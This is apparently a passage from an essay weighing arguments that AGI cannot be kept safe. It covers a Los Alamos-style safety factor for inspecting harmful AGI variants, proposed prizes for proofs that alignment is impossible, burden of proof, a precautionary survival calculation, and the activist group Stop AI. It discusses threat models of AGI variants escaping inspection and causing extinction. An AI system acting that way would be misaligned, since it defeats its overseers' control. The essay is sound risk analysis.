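At a temperature of over 100 billion degrees, the energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb far larger than any then under consideration, and the physicists found a further effect that would cool the air. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had too little experimental support. They finished the report after the first bomb test in July 1945, although scientists had done some calculations before the test. The worry came back in the 1970s after an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023).

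The same method could in principle work for an AGI. In the earlier example, harmful variants had a 1% copying advantage, so inspectors had to remove about 1% of them per cycle to stop them from spreading. The inspectors removed 2%, which gives a safety factor of about 2. An engineer following the Los Alamos approach would assume the largest plausible copying advantage and the worst plausible inspection, then check that the safety factor stayed above 1 for every harmful variant.

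The last part is the hardest because nobody can list every way in which an AGI's parts might change. Physicists could list the reactions worth worrying about in air because it is mostly nitrogen and oxygen. If inspectors could never detect some harmful variant of an AGI or its effects, the safety factor for that variant would be zero. An engineer would therefore have to find a limit that covered all variants, perhaps by measuring the damage they caused instead of looking for the variants.

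*If We Had Known the Atmosphere Would Ignite*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, imagines that physicists had proved a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, in which case presumably nobody would have tested one. The post asks whether people are trying hard enough to prove that alignment is impossible, and proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof. It accepts that alignment might be extremely hard but not provably impossible.

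One commenter imagined a senator confronting the head of an AI company with a proof that alignment is impossible, and the executive replying that its assumptions didn't apply to the company's system. Another pointed out that a result like the halting problem wouldn't be enough, because people need only one aligned AI. The proof would have to show that nobody can ever verify even one aligned AI, and even then a company might go ahead if it was 99.9% sure its AI was aligned.

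In the comments on *If We Had Known the Atmosphere Would Ignite*, someone suggested that the prize also reward disproofs, as mathematical prizes usually do, and the poster agreed. This would make the prize much more useful, because it would pay people to attack the weakest premise as well as defend it. $10 million is tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI. The organisers would first have to write definitions that both sides accepted, which would itself be an achievement.

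### Who should have to prove what

Yampolskiy complains that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, which puts the burden of proof on people who want to build AGI. If an AGI could kill everyone, its builders should have to meet a higher standard than the developers of earlier technologies, few of which would have passed such a test. The Wright brothers didn't begin with a proof that safe flight was possible, and doctors used anaesthetics long before anyone understood how they worked. But an early plane crash killed one or two people, and engineers could learn from it.

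That standard needn't be certainty. American nuclear regulators, for instance, aim to keep serious core damage to less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a company has to present evidence about its design before it can run a reactor. A company that wanted to build self-sufficient machinery could likewise be required to show that the long-run risk of extinction was below some agreed limit. If it couldn't, it shouldn't build the machinery, even if nobody had proved it dangerous.

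Landry and Ellen also have a burden of proof, because they claim that *no* design could ever meet the limit. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* explains that if alignment efforts are doomed, intelligent outsiders need to be able to verify the reasoning as easily as possible. If they aren't doomed, a false alarm does a lot of harm, because most responses to it are costly or destructive. Landry's argument is currently not easy enough for outsiders to verify.

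Some researchers think the problem is large but finite. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the work required with past engineering projects. It guesses that making AI safe is harder than developing steam engines and probably easier than the Apollo programme, and that 10% to 20% of the work is done. These are rough guesses about a wider problem than Landry's. The essay also predicts that the work will finish too late at the present pace, so it recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

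### The precautionary argument

Ellen thinks uncontainability is enough reason to stop. Someone can believe that an AGI has a fair chance of leaving people alive and still refuse to build it because nobody can keep the risk acceptably low. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a related conclusion by arguing that predicting what a more intelligent system will do is a more basic problem than aligning it, and that the prediction problem may have no solution. If it has none, nobody could predict the results of AGI, and people would have to rethink their approach to AI safety and politics.

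This is a better argument for stopping than the convergence claim because it requires far less. But precaution also has to account for the risks of going without AGI. A simple calculation can include both those risks and the risks of building it.

Take the earlier example, in which people face a 0.05% risk of extinction each year without an AGI, and a safe enough AGI would cut the total to 0.03%. Over 500 years, people would have a 78% chance of surviving without the AGI and an 86% chance with it. Now let q be the probability that Landry is right and that any AGI would cause extinction within that time. If people build one and leave it running, their chance of surviving is

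(1 − q) × 86%.

This falls below 78% once q is more than about 9.5%. When q is 20%, it is about 69%. So someone who thinks Landry is probably wrong could still have a strong reason not to build an AGI.

People could also study the argument before deciding whether to build the AGI. Suppose q is 20%, a century of research would settle whether Landry is right, and people would then build the AGI only if he were wrong. Their chance of surviving all 500 years would be about 83%, compared with 69% if they built it now and 78% if they never built it. The numbers are invented, and research might settle nothing, but the example shows why checking the argument properly could be very valuable.

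A calculation like this is easy to abuse, because anyone can assign a 10% probability to a frightening idea. A complicated argument that few people can follow doesn't justify that probability just because nobody has refuted it. The value of q should depend on how well the premises hold up under tests like those above. For now, reasonable people could choose very different values.

### How Stop AI has used the claim

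Ellen helps organise Stop AI, an activist group that wants a permanent ban on AGI and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Ellen explained the blockade in *why stop ai is barricading openai* and, in the comments, defended the argument that no AGI can stay safe in the long run. Kwa replied that people could change incentives so that harmless AI systems spread more successfully than harmful ones. If so, Kwa didn't see how anyone could be 99% confident in Landry's conclusion.

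The claim is important to the group's case for a permanent ban, because a problem that was merely unsolved would justify only a temporary halt. A permanent ban could also be defended on practical grounds, since companies might find a way around any temporary halt. But a halt that lasted until a builder could show the risk was below an agreed limit would stop the same companies today, and people could support it without accepting Landry's argument.
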